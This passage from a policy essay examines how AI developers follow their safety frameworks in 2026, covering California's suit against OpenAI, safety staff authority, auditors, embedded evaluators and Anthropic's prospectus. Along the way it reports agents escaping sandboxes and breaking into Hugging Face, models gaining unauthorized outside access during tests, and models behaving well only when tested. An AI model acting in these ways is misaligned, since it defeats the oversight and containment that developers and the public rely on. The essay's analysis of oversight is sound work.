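The releases are informative even if OpenAI complied with the law. If a factory introduced a new inspection procedure and none of its later inspection reports mentioned it, one would suspect that the inspectors were still using the old one. OpenAI's staff seem to have kept rating models as High or Critical, as they had before SB 53. This is some evidence that the Preparedness Framework had become routine and that the legal framework had not, at least in its first four months.

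OpenAI might have assigned tiers in places outsiders can't see, such as internal records or a report to the EU's AI Office. Four months is also a short time to change how a company documents its releases. But OpenAI could have answered much of the criticism by adding one line with the tier to a system card.

### The attorney general's suit

Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, so the Midas Project could do little more than publicize its allegation. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. His office served a subpoena on the company at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

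California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance provisions of its Civil Code, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on a business's violation of another law. The caption alone doesn't show whether the state is using SB 53 in that way.

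The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about it. It describes the Hugging Face attack as the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping their test environment, and it allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

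OpenAI has objected to being singled out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

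The state's allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" bears directly on internalization and is close to what SB 53 prohibits. OpenAI states in its legal framework that it continuously monitors the environments where it keeps its frontier models, and that it runs models in sandboxes (isolated test environments) with restricted outside connections by default. If the state's account is right, OpenAI's practice fell well short of that description. This would not automatically be a violation, because a company can apply a control that then fails, and the framework applies only "in some cases" to models that OpenAI uses internally.

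The state may have had practical reasons to rely on older laws. Under SB 53, it can seek only a fine that OpenAI could easily pay, while a nuisance claim can lead to a court order changing how the company tests its models. By using the older laws, the state also avoids arguing over what "appropriate" or "in some cases" means in a document OpenAI wrote. If it chose them to avoid that argument, the vagueness of the legal framework was already protecting the company, as Edelman's theory would predict.

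No penalty under SB 53 had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The law had been in effect for less than a year, and the state has to win or settle a case before it can collect a penalty, so the lack of reported penalties is weak evidence about whether companies were complying. But developers had not yet learned from experience what penalty to expect for breaking a framework. If they took their legal frameworks seriously during 2026, they did so because of the threat of enforcement, the publicity, or their own standards.

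The dispute over the subpoena is harder to interpret. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and says the company responded with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A company whose framework was only for show would want to hide its internal records, but lawyers usually advise any company that expects a lawsuit to hand over as little as possible, whatever its records contain.

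The suit could eventually provide the evidence that outside assessments have lacked. If it goes ahead, the state can demand test logs, internal messages and minutes of the meetings at which OpenAI approved its experiments. These would show whether anyone at those meetings consulted either framework, and what happened to an engineer who said the sandbox was not secure.

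## Safety jobs, auditors and board oversight

An engineer who thinks the sandbox for a test is insecure can warn a manager, but the manager can ignore the warning. Professional standards would help the engineer, because the manager would know that anyone else hired for the job would object too. Formal authority, such as a rule that the test cannot start without the engineer's signature, would help more. A developer can employ hundreds of safety staff who have no professional standards to rely on and no formal authority.

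### How professions carry norms

DiMaggio and Powell traced normative pressure, the kind closest to internalization, to professions. Members of a profession learn the same things in similar schools and stay in touch through associations and job changes. Companies that hire from this pool get people who would handle a problem in much the same way wherever they worked. A financial auditor who changes firms already accepts that clients may not edit the audit opinion. The auditor could also lose their license for agreeing to an improper request, so refusing protects their career too.

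Frontier safety work has some marks of a profession and lacks others.

| Mark of a profession | Frontier safety work at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared training | Partial. There is no standard degree, though many staff come from machine learning research, and fellowships such as MATS have trained several hundred people |
| A credential needed to practice | None. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a certificate in AI governance, but nobody needs it to test a frontier model |
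| An association with its own standards | Early. METR, Transluce and other outside evaluators formed the AI Evaluator Forum in late 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's members are companies |
| Careers that cross firms | Strong |
| Loyalty to standards outside the employer | Visible in public letters and resignations |
| Power to discipline members | None yet, though California has begun to create one for auditors |

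Safety work looks most like a profession in its job market. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's work on how models should respond to distressed users, made the same move around the start of 2026. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its preparedness work. People who make these moves bring their habits with them and know that former colleagues are watching.

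When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticized the company publicly under their own names. Barak called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said that his criticism was not about competition, though OpenAI competes with xAI. No American law required such a report at the time, so at least some researchers already considered publishing one part of the job.

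### The example of corporate privacy officers

The job of corporate privacy officer was once about as undefined as frontier safety work is now. Around 1990, H. Jeff Smith studied how American companies handled personal data and found that executives mostly neglected the subject until an outside threat forced them to act. About two decades later, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers at leading companies. Many were senior executives with access to the board, and they had placed staff in business units to raise privacy questions while products were still being designed.

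Bamberger and Mulligan credited several changes. The Federal Trade Commission had started to punish "unfair or deceptive" uses of data without defining them. State laws, beginning with California's in 2003, made companies tell customers about data breaches, so failures became public and expensive. Privacy officers had also formed an association, where they exchanged information and certified newcomers.

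The law's vagueness seems to have helped privacy officers. Chief executives couldn't use a checklist to predict what the Commission would punish next, so they needed somebody whose judgment regulators respected. In a later study of five countries, Bamberger and Mulligan found that privacy officers had the most influence in the United States and Germany, and less in countries where the job had become paperwork.

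This complicates Edelman's account, in which a vague law mainly produces structures for show. A vague law can also strengthen the one employee who understands it, if the company fears the regulator. SB 53 is vague, but developers had little reason yet to fear it. It also doesn't cover the 2026 incidents that most resembled a data breach, in which a model escaped during internal testing.

The privacy officers' success had limits too. Bamberger and Mulligan chose companies with a reputation for handling privacy well. Ari Waldman later interviewed engineers at technology companies and found that many rarely dealt with the privacy staff, and that the officers' broad idea of privacy had often become just a form to fill out by the time it reached product design. Companies can also cut back an established privacy function, as Meta did in October 2025 when it laid off some of the people who reviewed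 its products for privacy risks and gave part of their work to automated systems.

### Who can overrule whom

Job titles say little about who wins an argument over a release. The three developers with the longest-standing frameworks divide the work differently.

| | Who evaluates | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal research and red teams | Internal and outside experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board |
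| OpenAI | The preparedness team, under its head | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety teams | The AGI Safety Council | Review councils, depending on the case | Not spelled out |

The table describes the arrangements in the companies' 2025 policies. On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the strongest position of any safety official below board level. The officer must approve a model before it goes ahead, interprets the policy in doubtful cases, and receives staff reports of violations. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. A cofounder is hard to ignore or fire, but a chief science officer helps direct the research that the Responsible Scaling Officer must judge.

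OpenAI separates these jobs more clearly and gives the safety staff less power. The head of preparedness runs the tests. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from several parts of the company, reads the results and recommends what to do, but the chief executive can reject its advice.

The Safety and Security Committee is a more serious check. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained terms that let the committee demand safety measures, up to halting a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI but not on the company's own board. Few AI safety bodies have powers backed by an outside government. Even so, the committee depends on management for most of its information, so it could miss a test it would want to stop.

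At Google DeepMind, cofounder Shane Legg has led the AGI Safety Council, which studies risks from very capable systems and recommends safeguards. A separate Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by senior executives, reviews projects. The 2025 framework named both, along with a compliance council at Google, as examples of bodies that might approve the response when a model reaches a warning level. It did not say which of them had to approve it, so outsiders can't tell whether any one council could delay a launch.

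Evaluators also need time and access to exercise their authority. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months previously. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient, which is plausible for some tests. But an evaluator who is allowed to object has little power to block a release with only a few days to find problems.

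The Hugging Face break-in produced the most direct evidence of safety jobs that carry no authority. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that company emails obtained by *The New York Times* indicate OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the attack, while executives pressed for faster testing. Emails that leak after a disaster are a biased sample, since warnings that management heeds seldom make the news. Still, these emails show what one would expect at a company where safety staff can advise but not decide.

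### Teams closed, people leaving and people arriving

OpenAI has closed three teams with a long-term safety mission. In 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had promised a fifth of its computing power, and then its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more capable AI. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the six or seven members to other work. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist.

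Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, also resigned, in February 2026. In a public letter, he wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions, both at the company and elsewhere. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of the company, told *Fortune* that about half of the roughly thirty people working there on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left.

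OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025 at a salary of $555,000 plus equity, and filled the post within about six weeks. Reed Hastings, the cofounder of Netflix, joined Anthropic's board in May 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joined in February 2026. Both directors know how to oversee a large company but did not make their careers in safety research.

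This evidence does not show a trend in either direction, mainly because developers rarely publish how many safety staff they have. The significance of ten resignations depends on whether the company also hired a hundred people in the same months. Closing a team is ambiguous too, because a company might spread safety staff among its product groups either to make safety part of everyone's work or to sideline it.

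A team's closure is more informative if the team had a role in approving releases, and none of the three teams OpenAI closed did. The preparedness team did have such a role, and it has survived several changes of leader: Aleksander Madry moved to other work in 2024, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela moved to recruiting in 2025, and Scandinaro arrived in 2026. OpenAI kept rating its models under the Preparedness Framework throughout. By Tolbert and Zucker's reasoning about practices that outlast the people who introduced them, this continuity is mildly encouraging, and it is better evidence of how OpenAI makes decisions than the resignations are.

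### Protection for people who speak up

Professionals with a duty to the public need to be able to tell the public, or at least a regulator, when their employer does something wrong. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press exposed it.

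The next month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up such agreements, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests they did not feel safe signing publicly.

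California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors on the reports every quarter. In the European Union, protections for people who report breaches of the AI Act have applied since August 2026.

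SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. A product engineer who notices a flaw in the sandbox might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports lawbreaking, but much of what would alarm a safety engineer is legal. SB 53 helps here by requiring a company to follow its own framework, so an employee who reports a broken commitment is reporting a violation. This requirement helps less when the commitment is vague.

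Employees have also organized across companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. Within days, more than 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse the same uses. The letter concerned military use, not capability thresholds. But the signatories were defending a competitor's commitment at some risk to their own employers' contracts, and many signed by name. This is hard to explain except as allegiance to a standard outside the firm.

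### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is President Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

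Most safety frameworks had no commitment to even an internal audit. If the signatories built all four layers, a worried engineer would have at least three places to take a complaint besides their manager.

Nothing compels the companies to follow the AI standards accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to.

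The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is softer. Each company "will aim to have" an independent committee meet by that same day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

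These targets measure whether positions exist, not how much authority they have. A company can hire an auditor quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have had internal safety teams for years, so the first deadline requires almost nothing of them. A board committee may also have less power than it appears to where a founder controls the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta and could replace directors who opposed him.

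The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains that it defines neither what qualifications auditors need nor what makes them independent. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge them, or agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants disclosure of conflicts of interest, defined criteria and outside review of the auditors' own work. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would presumably gain from such rules, but the gap does exist, and two signatories could meet the same deadline with audits of very different quality.

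### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers gave outside evaluators access before the White House asked them to. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies' redactions removed almost nothing that mattered to its conclusions. SB 53 requires developers only to disclose how they use outside evaluators, so these four went beyond the law, six months before the accord. This is some of the better evidence that outside review was becoming normal, at least among companies that could choose whether to join the next round.

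After the summer's break-ins, evaluators pressed for more. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so a finished model may behave well in a test and badly elsewhere. Signs of this may be easier to find in records of its training. Alexander Meinke of the evaluator Apollo Research told TechCrunch that the public relied entirely on companies to check whether an AI had ever tried to undermine its own safety training and to report truthfully what they found. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the interviews, reports that the evaluators also wanted to know whether they would be independent overseers or contractors working on the companies' terms.

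Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said his company would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work, and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

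That last power mattered in November, when METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgment without being able to check it. Even so, Anthropic let six outsiders read its internal records and then say publicly how much it had removed, which is some evidence against decoupling.

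OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, the day California sued it. METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its job looks more like contract work than oversight.

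Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it, such as an engineer's private warning about a sandbox, unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

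In a generally approving review, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found them unacceptable. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks only for an outside evaluator, and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. If OpenAI now measures itself against the accord, that weaker shared commitment may have replaced Altman's stronger one.

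The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

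DiMaggio and Powell's theory suggests that members of a profession can't easily avoid feeling awkward about condemning each other's work, because they are bound by the same ties that spread the profession's norms. The accounting profession manages this problem with formal rules about who may audit whom.

### Rules for auditors

According to the Governor of California, the state enacted two laws on AI auditing and verification in 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 provides for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models for safety.

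Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the version of the bill before the Assembly in July, which would create a seven-member commission by July 2027 to write two kinds of standard. The minimum standard would test whether a model complies with state law, and the advanced standard would test whether it substantially exceeds the law's requirements. Only auditors with proven expertise could become verification organizations. The commission would also draw up procedures for suspending or removing auditors who misrepresented findings, kept poor records or had a conflict of interest. One of the seven seats would go to the president of the state's Board of Accountancy, so legislators evidently had the accounting profession in mind.

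If the final law resembles that version, a body will have the power to end a frontier auditor's career, which is the feature of a profession that frontier auditing most clearly lacks. But the July bill did not require any developer to hire an auditor, and it said that failing a standard would not by itself create legal liability. The recommendations Governor Newsom released in November would make independent testing compulsory, but until the legislature acts on them, California will not require developers to hire auditors.

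Technology trade associations opposed SB 813. Anthropic's position on outside testing has hardened, according to the committee's account. In 2024 the company thought it was too early to say what standards a testing regime should use. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory third-party tests of the most powerful models, and for the power to block or reverse the release of any that failed. Anthropic proposed that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer and be free to publish anything that isn't confidential. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, but it would give outsiders a power over Anthropic that METR doesn't have.

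Several groups are trying to define what an audit should contain before a government does. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 with $7.5 million. AVERI does not conduct audits itself, but it has proposed four levels of assurance, from short reviews that rely heavily on what the company says to investigations thorough enough for rival governments to trust. Such a scale would show readers when two signatories of the accord had bought very different levels of assurance. Audit methods also have to keep up with the models, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models are changing faster than they are.

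An audit standard also needs someone to insist on it. Financial auditors have much of their standing because lenders and shareholders won't put money into a company without audited accounts. Brundage has suggested that investors, insurers and large customers could create a similar demand for AI audits before any law does.

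## What investors, customers and insurers ask for

Shops that accept payment cards follow a security standard written by card companies rather than legislators. Visa, Mastercard and others published it in 2004 and enforce it by contract. If a shop ignores it, the shop's bank can pass on penalties and eventually stop handling its card payments. Many shopkeepers routinely fill in the yearly security questionnaire, though few have strong views about encryption.

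If investors, customers and insurers expected every frontier developer to have a safety framework, and charged a developer more or stopped dealing with it when it broke its framework, following the framework would become a normal part of doing business. This would be coercive pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, so compliance would at first show little about what developers believe, but a habit formed this way can continue after the pressure ends.

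### When outside pressure is strong enough

A company that cared only about money would keep a safety commitment when

*pL* > *C*

A company has a financial reason to keep a commitment when *pL* > *C*, where *C* is the cost of keeping it, *L* is what the company would lose if outsiders learned of a breach, and *p* is the chance that they would learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding back a model for two months costs $500 million, and that customers would cancel contracts worth $4 billion over a breach. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected loss is $400 million, so the company releases the model. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss rises to $800 million, so the company waits.

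An outside auditor raises the probability that a breach is discovered (*p*), and a cancellation clause raises the company's loss if it is (*L*). Either may achieve little alone, because customers can't act on a breach they never hear about, and the company loses nothing if an audit finds a breach but nobody acts on it.

A customer form that asks whether a supplier practices "responsible AI" provides very weak evidence, since every supplier will answer yes. A contract that lets the customer leave if the developer breaks its safety framework would be strong evidence. So would a lender charging more interest, or an insurer refusing cover, because the developer broke it.

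One general reason to expect weak pressure is that most of the harm would fall on other people. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient records worries about privacy and mistakes. If the same model helps a stranger grow a virus, the hospital suffers no more than its neighbors do, so it has little reason to pay extra for a developer that prevents this. Very large investment funds are a partial exception, because a fund that owns shares in nearly every listed company would lose money in a catastrophe whichever developer caused it.

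### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before its first public sale of shares. The document presents safety mainly as a duty. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

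That duty leaves the company a lot of discretion. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought him unsuited to running the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. By the same logic, Anthropic's directors may hold back a profitable model, but the duty doesn't specify when they must. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, which excludes the outsiders it is supposed to protect.

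The prospectus also describes a possible conflict between safety and the business. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic tells investors its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. If the safeguards fall behind, the company must either delay the release or depart from its if-then commitment.

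Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal business. On this reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 run to about 69,800 words by Mills's count, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The amount of warning is less informative than it looks, because American law makes a company liable for misleading the people who buy its shares, which gives its lawyers every reason to list whatever might go wrong.

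The same liability could eventually help the norm. A developer that breaks a promise in a blog post mostly risks criticism. If it had repeated the promise to investors and the share price fell when the truth came out, they could sue. Boeing's shareholders brought a similar suit after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, accusing the directors of failing to monitor safety. In 2021 the directors' insurers agreed to pay $237.5 million to settle the case, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety. Anthropic is also a Delaware corporation, so its directors have a similar reason to want regular safety reports.

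Anthropic's spending commitments create pressure not to delay models. Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of the agreements require minimum payments however little customers buy. A developer that holds back a finished model still has to pay for its data centers. The pressure was not yet acute in 2026. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. It could have afforded to delay a model by a few months.

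### What investors paid

Investors read these warnings and bought the shares eagerly. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that the company had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share, and that the $83 price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97, even though American stock indexes had hit seven-month lows.

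Investors also paid for Anthropic's fast growth and leading product, so there is no way to tell how much of the price, if any, was a reward for the caution in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The prospectus also disclosed that four Anthropic models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company still raised its price, perhaps because much of this was already known by October.

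Companies that did worse on safety also raised money. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI a few months before going public in June, held the previous record of $75 billion. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave xAI a failing grade that summer. But SpaceX's investors were also buying into its rocket and satellite businesses, so they may hardly have thought about xAI's safety practices.

Zhipu and MiniMax make a cleaner comparison because AI models are their main business. Zhipu promised at Seoul to publish a framework, and MiniMax later made the same promise. Neither had published one when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax's shares roughly doubled on the first day. The missing frameworks evidently did not deter these investors, who may have thought that Chinese regulation mattered more or that neither company's models were dangerous enough to need one.

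Financial analysts have started to ask about safety. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* mentions the Responsible Scaling Policy and advises investors to look for disclosures about safety incidents, governance and testing. It also advises them to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what the company earns from its most capable models, though an investor might watch for this in the hope that the safeguards stay weak.

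OpenAI postponed its share sale in September 2026. *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI* (Barmann, 2026) connects the decision to public alarm after another widely shared open letter about catastrophic risk. That alarm may have contributed to the delay, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic sold a record amount of stock to much the same investors two months later.

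### Shareholder votes

Shareholders can also press a company by voting on resolutions, several of which have concerned AI. At Apple in February 2024, a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines won 37.5% of the vote, with support from Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British fund manager Legal & General. Proposals for reports on AI-generated misinformation won about 21% at Microsoft in December 2023, and about 18% at Alphabet and 17% at Meta the next spring. The Alphabet and Meta results understate support among ordinary investors, because the founders hold shares with extra votes.

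These are respectable numbers for resolutions that management opposed. But the resolutions were weak by the standard above, because they asked for reports about misinformation and ethics, which a company could have provided without setting any capability thresholds. Norway's fund came closer to the subject in an August 2023 position paper, where it asked boards to understand how their companies use AI and to manage its risks, but it did not specify what a developer should do when a model fails a test.

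At Anthropic, ordinary shareholders could not pass a resolution against the founders' wishes, because the seven cofounders control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This arrangement makes it equally hard for investors to force the company to drop its safety policy or to keep it, though those who dislike a decision can still sell their shares.

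### What customers write into contracts

Business customers already ask AI suppliers for certificates. A common one is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses them regularly and reviews its own performance. The standard doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be before the company must hold it back, so a developer with very loose thresholds could pass. Certification probably still helps by making some internal review routine.

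The United States government has gone much further as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to include terms in their contracts for language models requiring the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency cancels because a supplier has broken these terms and failed to fix the problem, the supplier must pay the cost of removing the model. The order was aimed at what the government considered political bias, but the same kind of clause could make a safety framework routine, because it sets a definite duty and makes the supplier pay for breaking it.

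Customers have the most reason to care about a framework's containment measures. A bank that lets an AI agent work inside its network would suffer directly if the agent broke through security controls, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. The bank might sensibly ask for the developer's test results and a right to cancel. It has much less at stake in the developer's biological weapons threshold.

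### Insurers

Insurers pay when something goes wrong, so they should care about prevention more than most customers do. In 1866, businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded a company that insured steam boilers only if its engineers could inspect them. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many insurers refused to sell cyber insurance to companies whose staff could log in with only a password. Many companies added a second login step to keep their policies.

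Many insurers initially pulled back from covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions, effective January 2026, that let insurers remove claims involving generative AI from ordinary liability policies. These exclusions apply regardless of how careful a company is, so they give a developer no particular reason to follow its safety framework, except that it has to pay for its own accidents.

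Insurance would work better as an indicator if coverage depended on safety practice. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, has written a standard for AI agents, arranges audits against it, and offers insurance to companies that pass. Its likely customers are businesses that sell agents built on another company's model, and a frontier developer's worst risks are much larger than theirs.

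In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. California's SB 53 counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, so even $300 million would cover less than a third of the damage in the smallest such disaster. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers have little reason to inspect safeguards against catastrophes they won't have to pay for.

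Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. American insurers pooled their money to provide a first layer of cover, and in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability beyond that. The pool's engineers still inspect power plants, because the pool has enough money at risk to make inspections worthwhile. A similar arrangement for AI could give insurers a reason to read safety frameworks closely, but setting it up would probably require a law.

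### The Pentagon's demand

The clearest case of a customer putting heavy pressure on a developer in 2026 was a demand for fewer restrictions. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to allow any lawful use. He threatened to cancel the contract and label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That designation, usually meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries, can stop military contractors from using a supplier's products in their defense work.

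Anthropic refused and lost the contract. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon applied the label. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

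The contract was small for a company whose annualized revenue was then about $14 billion. The designation was a much bigger threat because it could scare away customers who had no dispute with Anthropic. The company acknowledges in its prospectus that buyers may delay or abandon purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. So the dispute may well lead to new contract terms, but they would protect customers from the consequences of Anthropic keeping its limits.

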